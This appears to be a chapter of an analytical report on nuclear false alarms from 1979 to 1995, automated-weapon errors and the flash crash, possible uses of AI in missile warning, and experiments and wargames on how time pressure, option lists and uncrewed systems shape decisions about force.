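Seven months later, at about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Its staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still sent crews to their bombers to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed missiles coming from Soviet territory. Later, the Pentagon's screen showed submarine missiles. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed these events for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

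Officers dismissed the warning because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different information. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that staff recognised the error within two or three minutes.

Standing down took much longer, roughly half an hour by the chronology in NORAD's *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980). The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the procedure for such a conference included preparing the Pacific Command's flying command post for take-off, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The president's emergency aircraft taxied into position and stopped there, according to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) passed on.

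Investigators traced the error to a 46-cent chip in a device that prepared NORAD's messages. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending out attack warnings with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some zeros to twos. On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. It recurred, and Strategic Air Command's crews started their engines again.

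The repairs were simple. NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings as test messages, added software to check outgoing messages, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the crews, although this check uses up some of the time the bombers would need to escape.

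Brown's explanation of the crews' haste shows that an earlier choice about forces created the time pressure. In the 1950s and 1960s, some nuclear-armed bombers were always in the air. By 1980 the bombers waited on the ground, so commanders had to ready them at any warning, however improbable.

Hart and Goldwater reported that between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless events and 147 about possible threats. Only four warnings led to a higher-level conference. Two of these were the alarms of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980. In the other two, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile, and a Soviet training launch briefly looked as if it might be heading for North America. At the time of the report, no alarm had ever reached the last stage, a conference that includes the president.

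### Petrov's judgement, 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow receiving data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, an alert went automatically to the general staff, and Petrov decided in less than five minutes that it was false. His decision was largely a guess, and he said later, "I had a funny feeling in my gut."

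He also had reasons to doubt the alarm, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. The radars could not have detected missiles until some minutes after launch, so at first the lack of a detection proved little. Sweeney (2022) reports in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* that he waited about 23 minutes before he could be certain. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the satellites registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket plumes.

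A confirmed alarm would not necessarily have led to a Soviet launch. Soviet planners had built their forces mainly to absorb a strike and retaliate with what survived, whereas popular accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war assume that the Soviet Union relied on launch on warning. A confirmed alarm would still have been very dangerous, with leaders already on edge after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

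The evidence for the Petrov case is much thinner than for the American alarms. It rests largely on what Petrov told journalists years later, and accounts disagree about whether he notified his superiors.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Officers at Russia's Olenegorsk radar station saw what looked like a four-stage missile. The rocket's altitude and range resembled those of the American submarine-launched Trident II, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Norway had given notice of the launch, but the message never reached the radar crews. The Nuclear Museum thinks a bureaucratic error was the most likely reason.

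The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. According to an anniversary item in SurvivalBlog's *Notes for Monday, January 25, 2016* (2016), Russian commanders worked out five minutes after launch that the rocket would land outside Russia, and three minutes later they concluded that it was probably not part of a surprise attack. The item is a weak source for these timings.

*The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020) questions a former CIA official's claim that the 1995 incident was the most dangerous moment of the missile age. The doubt seems justified, since one rocket on course to miss Russia was a poor reason to start a nuclear war. But the incident does show that an alarm can reach the president even when tensions are low. Chatham House researchers compared it with the 1983 alarm to see how much political tension matters. The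 1983 alarm did not reach the country's leader, although relations were far worse then.

Tension may affect how people interpret a warning more than how far they pass it on. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* argues that officers in 1979 were sceptical from the start because tension was low. That probably understates the tension, since US-Soviet relations had worsened over the previous year and the invasion of Afghanistan was weeks away. Still, 1979 was not a crisis like Cuba in 1962, and the Bayes example showed how much more believable the same alarm becomes when leaders already expect an attack.

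### Four good endings

Brown assured Carter that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. Four false alarms that ended safely are too few to support that claim. Even if each alarm had a 50% chance of ending in disaster, all four would end safely about one time in sixteen. The sample is also biased, because if a false alarm had started a nuclear war, probably nobody would have survived to publish the files.

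Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, thinks the circumstances were lucky, because American officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse if the false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. Sagan also argues that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting deeper faults in the command system. The technical findings partly support this argument, since investigators never reproduced the 1979 failure, and Brown later told a surprised Carter that the suspect chip would not fail again in tests.

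Precautions can also alarm the other side. In 1980, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond, setting off a chain reaction. One official would not rule it out and could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Schelling described this spiral, in which both sides start their engines before anyone has decided to attack.

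Much of the record is still secret. Pentagon censors removed large parts of Brown's first memo to Carter about the June alarms. The public did not learn of a smaller false alert on 28 May 1980 until 2012. There is far less documentation from the Soviet and Russian side.

### When machines act before people can check

In the four alarms, a warning had to pass through several people and procedures before weapons could be used. The American Patriot air-defence system allows much less checking. Its software tracks and classifies incoming objects, and the system can fire automatically or with an operator's approval.

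On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both of its crew. The software had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired, believing they were defending themselves. A British military inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later criticised Patriot's heavily automated operation and the training that encouraged crews to trust the software.

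The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in a similar position to officers who receive a nuclear warning and have no second sensor to check it against. A person made the final decision, but had very little control because there was only one minute to decide and one classification to rely on. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers could compare the computer's picture with direct sensor feeds.

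The comparison between a Patriot crew and a president deciding on a nuclear launch is limited because the stakes and setting differ. A Patriot crew that waits may die within seconds, and in a war it has good reason to expect incoming fire. A president who waits would still have submarines that could retaliate. A mistaken Patriot launch may kill a few people, but a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions and bring immediate retaliation.

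The stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows what can happen when automated systems react to one another. US regulators traced it to a program that began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2.32 p.m. The program adjusted its selling speed to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

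At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, some to as little as a penny, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Each trading program followed its own rule, and the damage came from how the rules interacted. Two countries' warning and alert systems could interact in the same way, with each treating the other's precautions as evidence of an attack. An exchange can stop all its traders at once and cancel the worst trades afterwards, but nobody has that power over two hostile governments, and a missile strike can't be cancelled. Pausing is also more dangerous for a government with vulnerable forces than for a trader, so a military version of the trading halt would work best between countries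 that could each wait safely.

### What AI might have changed

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) surveys several projects that aim to improve missile warning with AI. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reject false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Such software might have rejected the false track that the radar produced from a falling rocket body in October 1979. It would not have helped with the simulated attack a month later or the faulty chip, because the sensors produced no false tracks in those cases. In 1995 it might have reinforced the crew's fears, because the research rocket flew like a missile.

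Another technique compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles. By 1980, American satellites already triggered warnings by matching what they detected against earlier Soviet launches, but natural phenomena still caused false alarms, as Hart and Goldwater described. Better matching could make a real difference. If reflected sunlight did cause the 1983 alarm, a program that could tell it from a rocket plume might have spared Petrov from having to decide whether the alarm was real.

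AI can also look for unusual sensor readings that suggest a fault. Agahi considers this especially useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. But in 1979 and 1980 the sensors were working properly, so the monitoring would have had to cover the computers and message lines as well to catch the problem. A program could easily have spotted the random twos in NORAD's messages, but so could ordinary error-checking, which NORAD installed.

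Protecting the network from false data may matter as much as recognising missiles. In their June 2026 review of AI and nuclear stability for War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp noted that AI work on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems was continuing.

In the most ambitious effort, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology, announced plans in September 2026 for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to identify space and missile threats. The software is meant to find connections that analysts might miss. In 1995, such a system could have linked Russia's radar track of a Norwegian research rocket to Norway's advance notice of the launch, if someone had entered the notice into the system.

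Combining sources can also hide errors. In the American false alarms, officers caught the errors because they could compare NORAD's picture with separate feeds from the sensors. If software merges everything into one assessment, officers may not see when the sources disagree. They would need to keep access to the separate feeds, along with the training and authority to use them.

### Too many false alarms and no attacks

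Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so developers have no real examples for training a program and must rely on test launches, simulations and false alarms. There are enough false alarms to estimate roughly what testing could establish. If a program correctly dismissed all 3,703 routine events from 1979 and early 1980, a standard rule of thumb would give 95% confidence that its true error rate is below 3 ÷ 3,703, or about 0.08%. At the early 1980 pace of roughly 4,500 events a year, an error rate just under that limit would still produce three or four false alarms a year.

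No such calculation is possible for real attacks, because there have been none. Developers can measure how often a program detects a simulated attack, but the 1979 alarm was itself a simulated attack. A program trained on similar simulations, and given only the data on NORAD's display, might well have classified it as real. Petrov's reasoning could also mislead a program. If it had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles, it might dismiss a small strike meant to kill the leadership.

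Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military understanding to judge whether it is a threat. Today's language models can read diplomatic cables and news reports quickly, so this gap is narrower than it was a few years ago. But the other government's intentions may still not appear in any document, and in 1995 even a routine notice failed to arrive. Agahi also warns against relying too heavily on AI assessments, citing targeting errors in the 2026 war with Iran.

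*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies several features of lower-risk uses, including small consequences, clear criteria for evaluation, time for human review, and the ability to isolate the system if it fails. Software that finds a deteriorating sensor during routine maintenance has all of these features, but few apply to deciding during an alarm whether missiles are real, since the software's rate of missed attacks is unknown and an officer may have only a minute or two to review its answer.

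*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that AI's effect on stability may change as people gain experience with it. Missile warning staff could gain some of that experience safely by running new software alongside the existing system and recording how it classifies every routine alarm. They would learn how often the software raises false alarms and whether officers begin to defer to it.

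Scharre and Depp also reported modest progress towards agreement among nuclear-armed states that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. They called China's public agreement to this with the United States in November 2024 a valuable first step. Such a commitment keeps a person in charge of the launch decision but does not guarantee that the person will have a second instrument to check.

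## Experiments on people deciding under time pressure

The false alarms cannot show how much the shortage of time mattered, because nobody can rerun them with more time. Experiments can vary the time and hold the rest of the situation fixed, but they are less realistic, since most participants are volunteers at a computer who know that no lives are at stake.

### Fifteen seconds, or at least thirty

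In *Shooting From the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer (2025) tested whether haste makes people more forceful. In June 2023 they asked 1,253 American adults to imagine being president. A hostile country had massed troops on the border of a smaller neighbour that mattered to the United States. The hostile country was not a democracy, had no nuclear weapons, and had about half the military strength of the US forces in the region. The president had demanded that it withdraw, but it had not. Participants could keep looking for a diplomatic solution or order air strikes from a nearby aircraft carrier.

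The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. They told one group that a rapid response was necessary and asked for an answer within 15 seconds, with a countdown on the screen. They asked the other group to think carefully about the pros and cons, and the software accepted no answer for the first 30 seconds. On average, the hurried group took 7 seconds and the slow group took 43. The estimated chance of choosing air strikes was 28% in the hurried group and 21% in the slow group, so the odds were about 1.5 times as high under time pressure, with a margin of error from roughly 1.1 to 2.0.

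Most people in a hurry still chose diplomacy, and haste raised support for strikes by only about 7 percentage points. The researchers also told half the participants that they had already threatened military consequences, which put their reputation at stake. This raised support for strikes by about as much as haste did, and deterrence theorists take the effect of such threats seriously. The researchers found no sign that the effect of haste differed between hawks and doves, between conservatives and liberals, or between people with and without a college education.

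A modest effect on one person can grow when several people have to decide. Suppose two leaders each decide once, independently, with the same probabilities as the participants. The chance that at least one of them chooses force is about 38% if both take their time and 48% if both hurry.

The experiment had no group that answered at its own pace, so it cannot show whether hurrying made people more willing to use force or the compulsory pause made them less willing. The instructions also differed in more than timing. Telling people that "a rapid response is necessary" may have made the crisis itself sound more dangerous, and the slow group was explicitly advised to weigh pros and cons. Rathbun and colleagues describe the time limit as a way to bring out intuition, and do not claim that leaders in real crises decide this fast. Even the two or three minutes that Lewis allows a president is many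 times longer than seven seconds.

The researchers explain this by evolution. They argue that in small groups, someone who hit back immediately was a more convincing opponent than someone who stopped to weigh the costs, because hesitating made him look as if he might back down. In their account, reasoning developed for persuading and bargaining, so it leads more naturally to diplomacy. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the experiments did not test it. The researchers borrowed their method from David Rand and colleagues, who had found that people were often more generous in games with money when they decided quickly. Time pressure may therefore favour whichever response comes naturally in a situation, which may be force when people are threatened.

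The payoff example assumed that a leader weighs the outcomes in the same way however little time is left. Under that assumption, a short decision window does harm only by leaving evidence unchecked. If the finding holds for leaders, and haste itself makes force more attractive, a leader with less time would also be willing to strike at a lower probability of attack.

### Hunches in a survey and in the archives

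The same researchers looked for the pattern in people under no time pressure. In May 2020 they surveyed 1,615 American adults. Some questions measured faith in intuition, with statements such as "I believe in trusting my hunches," and others measured how much people enjoy hard thinking. Participants then rated two beliefs from deterrence theory on a five-point scale: that the United States must demonstrate its resolve so that others do not take advantage, and that when one country falls to an aggressor, its neighbours tend to follow.

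The more people trusted their intuition, the more they agreed with both statements. A rise of one standard deviation in faith in intuition, which is a typical gap between two people, went with a rise of 0.24 points on the first belief and 0.17 on the second. The result held when the researchers removed 116 responses that may have come from bots or people abroad. But people who enjoyed hard thinking were neither more nor less doubtful about deterrence on either statement, so the survey supports only half of the argument. The link with intuition is also only a correlation, and something else about intuitive people may explain their views.

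To study real policymakers, the researchers analyzed 300 volumes of declassified American foreign policy documents from 1945 to 1988, containing more than 142 million words of memos, letters and cables. A computer model placed each word in a mathematical space based on the words that appeared within six words of it, so that words used in similar contexts ended up close together. The researchers then compared words representing intuition, such as "hunch", "instinct" and "feel", with words representing deliberation, such as "examine", "calculate" and "study". One of their examples is a 1968 note by George Carver, an official working on Vietnam, who had a "strong visceral hunch, unsupported by evidence" that Hanoi was planning a major move.

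On a closeness scale from −1 to 1, the intuition words were 0.10 closer than the deliberation words to terms such as "deter", "credible" and "strength" (range 0.04 to 0.17 under random resampling of the documents). They were 0.17 further from terms such as "negotiate" and "cooperate" (range 0.09 to 0.22). A longer list of words gave similar results.

This is the only one of the three studies that covers people who held power, but its evidence is the least direct. The documents do not record how quickly anyone reached a view. In diplomatic prose, "we feel that" is often a polite way of stating a position, and "study", "discuss" and "coordinate" are ordinary committee language. The analysis makes it less likely that the link between gut feeling and deterrence is peculiar to online volunteers, but it provides little evidence of how a shorter deadline would have affected the officials who wrote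 the documents.

### President for fifteen minutes

A virtual-reality study called the Nuclear Biscuit simulates the launch decision much more closely. The biscuit is the card with the codes that identify a president who orders a nuclear strike. The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt built the simulation and used it to collect data from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. They recruited two groups, Princeton students and policy professionals based in Washington.

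*15 Minutes to Save the World*, from IFSH, Kütt's institute in Hamburg, describes a simulation in which participants put on a headset and take the oath as president. Warning systems report missiles heading for the United States, and participants have 15 minutes to respond before the missiles destroy the American silos. The retaliatory strikes they can choose from would kill between 5 and 45 million people. The simulation ends when a military aide displays the codes, so participants never learn whether the attack was real. The podcast notes in *Inside the Nuclear Decision* (Riles) give seven minutes for the decision itself, as does Blair's schedule.

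Most participants launched. In a *Guardian* report reprinted as ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*, Kütt said that most people had picked an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". Published accounts disagree about the share who launched. One says 90% of 79 participants did, while Riles gives two-thirds, without a sample size.

The public record does not resolve the difference between the two figures. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) includes transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews, but the dataset's description gives no launch rate. The figures may refer to different groups of people. A seminar summary from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security mentions "an experiment and two controlled observations", so there was more than one set of results. In both figures, a majority chose to launch, but neither is reliable enough to use as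 an estimate of what a president would do.

Weiner told *The Guardian* that participants wished they knew more, or thought that something was unclear, but felt pressure to decide anyway. According to Riles, many launched even after warnings that the alarm might be false. Weiner thinks this happens because people in a crisis fall back on learned language and institutional habits, and so try to protect military assets before human lives. The deadline in this scenario comes from one of those assets, the silo missiles, and a real president who let it pass would still have the submarines.

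The study can't show how many participants would have launched with more time, though, because all of them faced a short deadline and there was no comparison group with, say, an hour. The design may also have encouraged launching, since someone who puts on a headset to play a president in a nuclear attack may feel that the exercise calls for action. The campaign group Global Zero, which wants to abolish nuclear weapons, helped to design and pay for the project. The results shouldn't be dismissed because of the group's involvement, but it does make publishing the full figures more important.

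IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill* reports that members of Congress from both parties and more than 30 senior staff also tried the simulation over four days in January. The researchers ran these sessions as demonstrations, separate from the 2021 data collection.

### What is on the list

The Nuclear Biscuit presented people with three strike options. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) studied how such a list can change a decision. They surveyed 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024, using a scenario that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had designed to resemble President Truman's choice in 1945. In the scenario, the United States is fighting a ground war against Iran that it expects to win. It could end the war immediately with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city, which in most versions would save all the American troops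 who would otherwise die.

At first, each participant could choose only between continuing the war and one nuclear strike. For half of them, the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and for the other half it would kill 2 million. Later in the survey, everyone chose again with both strikes among the options.

| Strike on the first list | Chose it at first | Chose the 100,000-death strike later | Chose the 2-million-death strike later | Chose either strike later |
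|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 34.9% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

On the first list, twenty times as many deaths lowered support by only four percentage points. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to psychic numbing, the failure of feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. Both 100,000 deaths and 2 million deaths seem terrible when seen alone, but 100,000 looks much better when people compare the two.

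Offering the smaller strike alongside the larger one raised overall support for using a nuclear weapon by 12 points. The people who switched to a nuclear strike included 169 who had at first preferred to continue the ground war, one of whom compared the choice to "a bargain". But across the two groups, 59 people who had first chosen a nuclear strike gave it up when they saw both options.

Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, written before the study appeared, explained the pattern as a decoy effect, in which a bad option makes a similar but better one look attractive. But when Slovic and colleagues added the larger strike to the smaller one, which is the true test of a decoy, total support barely changed. The large change came from adding a less destructive option to a more destructive one. This matters because military planners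 often propose smaller nuclear options to give a president alternatives to an enormous strike. These options may reduce the damage if a president was going to use nuclear weapons anyway, but they may also persuade a president who would otherwise have refused.

Both groups ended up with the same three options, but 40% of one group wanted a nuclear strike, compared with 32% of the other. The option people saw first still affected their preferences. In a real crisis, staff might send a first proposal and then a revised one, and the order could influence the decision even if the final list were complete.

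Weiner tested a different change to the list. In her survey experiment, some participants saw only nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others also saw an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when the list included that option, though Scientific American's description of the experiment gives no percentages. Many of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente similarly report in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that many people choose "no launch" when they can see it, and that most choose some form of retaliation when they cannot.

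Weiner concludes that people under stress lack the presence of mind to ask for something nobody has offered, and she wants advisers always to present not launching as an option. A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that people answering a survey usually assume they must pick one of the answers provided, whereas a president knows he or she can withhold the order. But the two explanations are hard to separate in a one-minute briefing, and an adviser who lists three strikes may also lead a president to assume that he or she must pick one.

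None of the published descriptions mentions a time limit in these surveys, so the list has an effect even without a deadline. A short deadline probably makes it stronger, because working out an alternative takes longer than choosing from a list. The finding applies directly to decision-support systems that propose or rank options. Whoever sets the rules for the list influences the decision, even if a human makes it. The American "dead hand" in manual mode would be an extreme case, because its list would hold a single response.

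### More information than anyone can absorb

AI may also leave people short of time by giving them too much to read. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an October article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that warnings, images and reports can now arrive faster than people can digest them. Some of this material will be false, but accurate information can also mislead a reader who lacks context. In their example, an AI system correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes the movement as possible preparation. In terms of the Bayes calculation, the error comes from the official's prior belief rather than the sensor.

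At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a president who spent all seven minutes of Blair's schedule reading would get through roughly 1,700 words, less than half the length of a long magazine article. A language model can write that much in well under a minute. Each additional report would leave the president less time to read the others or think about them.

Time pressure starts below the decision-makers, with the analysts who check the evidence. Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) warns that fake videos, invented eyewitness accounts and altered satellite data overload these analysts. Such material takes up time even when they catch it, as the fake video did in Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop.

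Slovic and Lin support their argument about AI with survey experiments that did not study AI. The surveys show that people can misjudge accurate casualty figures. Slovic and Lin infer that better information from AI would not be enough to ensure good judgement, and that inference is sound. The claim that the volume of AI-generated material itself worsens leaders' decisions still needs a test in which some participants receive much more material than others. AI could also relieve the problem, because the models that produce reports can sort and condense them. An official with a good summary might understand more in seven minutes than one with a stack of cables, but would depend on software to select what to leave out, with no time to read the originals.

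### When a deadline helps

Research on emergency services presents time pressure more favourably. *How time pressure improves decision making in emergencies* (Fradera, 2015) describes a two-day exercise in which nearly 200 professionals from 14 agencies, including police, transport, health and science advisers, dealt with an imaginary plane crash over a city. Each agency sat in its own room and received the information it would have had in a real crash. Laurence Alison and colleagues studied the exercise and followed six issues that experts had judged critical.

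When an issue needed a response from more than two agencies, people were more likely to act successfully if they felt time was short. Without that pressure, staff went on collecting information inside their own agency and put off coordinating with the others. The researchers call this decision inertia. People facing a choice between bad outcomes expect to regret whatever they do, so they delay, and the undecided question keeps taking up their attention.

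The study also suggests why experienced people can make good decisions quickly. Experts often recognise a familiar type of situation and choose a suitable response without comparing every possibility. Under a deadline, they are more inclined to trust this recognition. Time pressure therefore affects a fire commander differently from someone imagining being president for the first time.

This evidence is also limited because the researchers compared different issues within one exercise, and the urgent issues may have differed from the others in ways besides time. One issue, the handover from the emergency services to the local authority, had no clear deadline and still went well because the strategy team had made it an explicit goal from the start. A clear goal may therefore partly substitute for a deadline.

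The emergency findings are hard to apply to a nuclear launch because they depend on decisions being reversible and on decision-makers having relevant experience. Part of the case for acting early is that people can monitor an imperfect decision and change it, as they can when ambulances are sent to the wrong side of a city. Firing missiles can't be undone. Warning officers gain some experience from routine alarms, and Petrov's case shows that a quick, intuitive judgement can favour restraint. But no president has ever faced a real nuclear attack, so a president would have no familiar pattern to recognise.

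The findings apply better to slower problems. When a government takes years to decide how to detect a rival's new weapon, several departments have to agree before anything happens, and the government can change course if it chooses badly. A deadline may well prevent more harm than it causes in such cases. Even in a fast crisis, a deadline might prompt separate command posts to compare what they are seeing.

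Older research helps reconcile the two sets of results. *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (George, 1986) describes the relation between stress and performance as an upside-down U. Some stress improves performance, but beyond a certain point it narrows attention and makes thinking rigid. This explains how a two-day deadline can help a rescue team while a seven-minute deadline can hurt a president's performance. The turning point varies with the person, the task and the group, so planners cannot use the curve to determine how many minutes are enough.

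### From volunteers to heads of government

George warned against applying laboratory results to leaders too readily. Most participants in stress experiments were students working alone on simple tasks. Political leaders are older, have usually learned to cope with hard decisions, and work with advisers and organisations that can support or restrain them. He observed that few leaders break down under pressure.

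But leaders' ways of coping with stress take time. When China entered the Korean War in 1950, President Truman first blamed his Republican opponents and only then settled down to deal with the crisis. George thought such a reaction could be useful because it gives a person under severe stress a chance to recover before deciding. In a crisis that needs an immediate answer, a leader may not have time to get past the first reaction. This is a better reason to think that haste could affect an experienced president than the seven-second survey answers are.

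Advisers are a less reliable safeguard than they appear. Rathbun and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which biases towards hawkish choices persisted, and may have worsened, when people decided in groups. They also cite a study of National Security Council records and 2,088 less formal presidential meetings, which found that hawks tended to prevail. Groups can still correct factual mistakes, as staff did during the false alarms. In a launch decision, however, advisers face the same deadline as the president, and they also help to write the list of options.

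The effect of the option list is the finding most likely to apply to a head of government, because leaders choose from lists that other people prepare, often on subjects they know little about. Haste probably shifts leaders' choices about force in the same direction, but we can infer almost nothing about the size of that effect in a nuclear crisis from a survey about air strikes on a weaker country. The Washington professionals in the Nuclear Biscuit are closer to real advisers than students are, though published accounts do not show whether they launched less often.

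Experiments on officials are possible. Smetana presented nuclear scenarios to British members of parliament and to American and British government employees in policy roles, but varied public support for a strike rather than the time they had to decide. A similar study that compared two deadlines would fill the largest gap in this evidence.

Average results can also mislead when one person makes the decision. In the survey by Slovic and colleagues, people with the most punitive views, measured by questions on issues such as the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as people with the least punitive views. That gap is far larger than the one between hurried and unhurried participants in the air-strike experiment. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different scenarios, but it suggests that who makes the decision may matter more than whether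 they have a few extra minutes.

How freely that person can act on a first impulse also matters. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, points out that many leaders of newer nuclear powers run personal regimes, where institutions and public opinion limit them less. She expects biases such as overconfidence to influence their decisions more. A volunteer deciding alone may be a fairly good model of a ruler whom nobody dares to contradict, though a poor one of a president who is consulting generals.

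## Wargames and surveys on machines in command decisions

Machines can change a crisis even when leaders have as much time as before. A government may lose a drone instead of a pilot, find a way to hack an enemy's missiles, or face an opponent who has handed the launch decision to a computer. Researchers study such changes with surveys and with wargames, exercises where players make decisions for opposing sides in an invented conflict. The players argue in teams, and many have worked in government or the armed forces, so they are more like a real crisis staff than volunteers who answer questions alone. But no lives are at stake in a wargame either, and researchers can rarely repeat one often enough to rule out chance.

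### Losing a drone, losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022) starts from these two cases in *Wargame of Drones* and tests whether the presence of a crew explains the difference in Russia's responses.

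He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams, each playing the planning staff of an American air operations centre. Every team had 30 minutes to respond to the same event, in which the fictional country Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

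All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, while none of the drone teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for future flights or a show of force. They joked about the loss, and one army officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that had lost a crew talked about deterring further attacks and recovering the bodies, and two of them planned to send forces into Katunia to do so. On the third team, a cyber operations officer argued for moving forces into position first and striking only if Katunia's behaviour did not change, but the rest of the team overruled the officer.

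Only seven teams took part, but all three in the crewed group chose strikes and none of the four in the drone group did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to choose strikes anyway, random assignment would put those three in the crewed group one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar scenario. On average, they too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. Officers therefore seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious, whether or not anyone dies.

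Apart from the number of teams, the main weakness is that no opposing side responded to the players' moves. A country that expects little punishment for shooting down drones may shoot down more of them, and Lin-Greenberg found evidence of this in another wargame. Suppose losing a crewed aircraft leads to air strikes 60% of the time and losing a drone leads to them 10% of the time. Using drones would then reduce the number of air strikes only if the enemy shot down fewer than six times as many drones as it would have crewed aircraft. The players were also military planners, who may worry less about public opinion than elected leaders do.

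Losing a drone may also leave a government more time to decide. There is no captured crew to rescue, and the government can keep the loss quiet while it considers what to do. Keeping a loss quiet is much harder when people die, as they did in 1969 when North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane with 31 Americans aboard.

### Machines that act before their owners

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports the results of a wargame in which machines made some of the decisions. In its future scenario, China was the dominant regional power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all four had AI and autonomous weapons. Players gave their systems more or less autonomy partly to signal how determined they were, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. In the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), lead researcher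 Yuna Wong said that the machines had escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage".

Before the game, Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much. But the fighting later killed people, and Wong said it was "a different game" after the first deaths, which sharply raised the tension.

The two studies tested different uses of uncrewed weapons, which can explain why they seem to disagree about whether such weapons calm a crisis. Lin-Greenberg's drone was remotely piloted, and a team of people spent half an hour discussing how to respond to its loss. In RAND's game, machines also made decisions. Taking people out of danger can slow escalation because it removes a reason to retaliate. If machines also make the decisions, escalation can speed up because there is no pause in which somebody might choose not to retaliate. The same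 weapon can have both effects. Sinking a robot patrol boat kills nobody on board, but if the boat returns fire on its own, it may kill enemy sailors before its owners know that a fight has begun.

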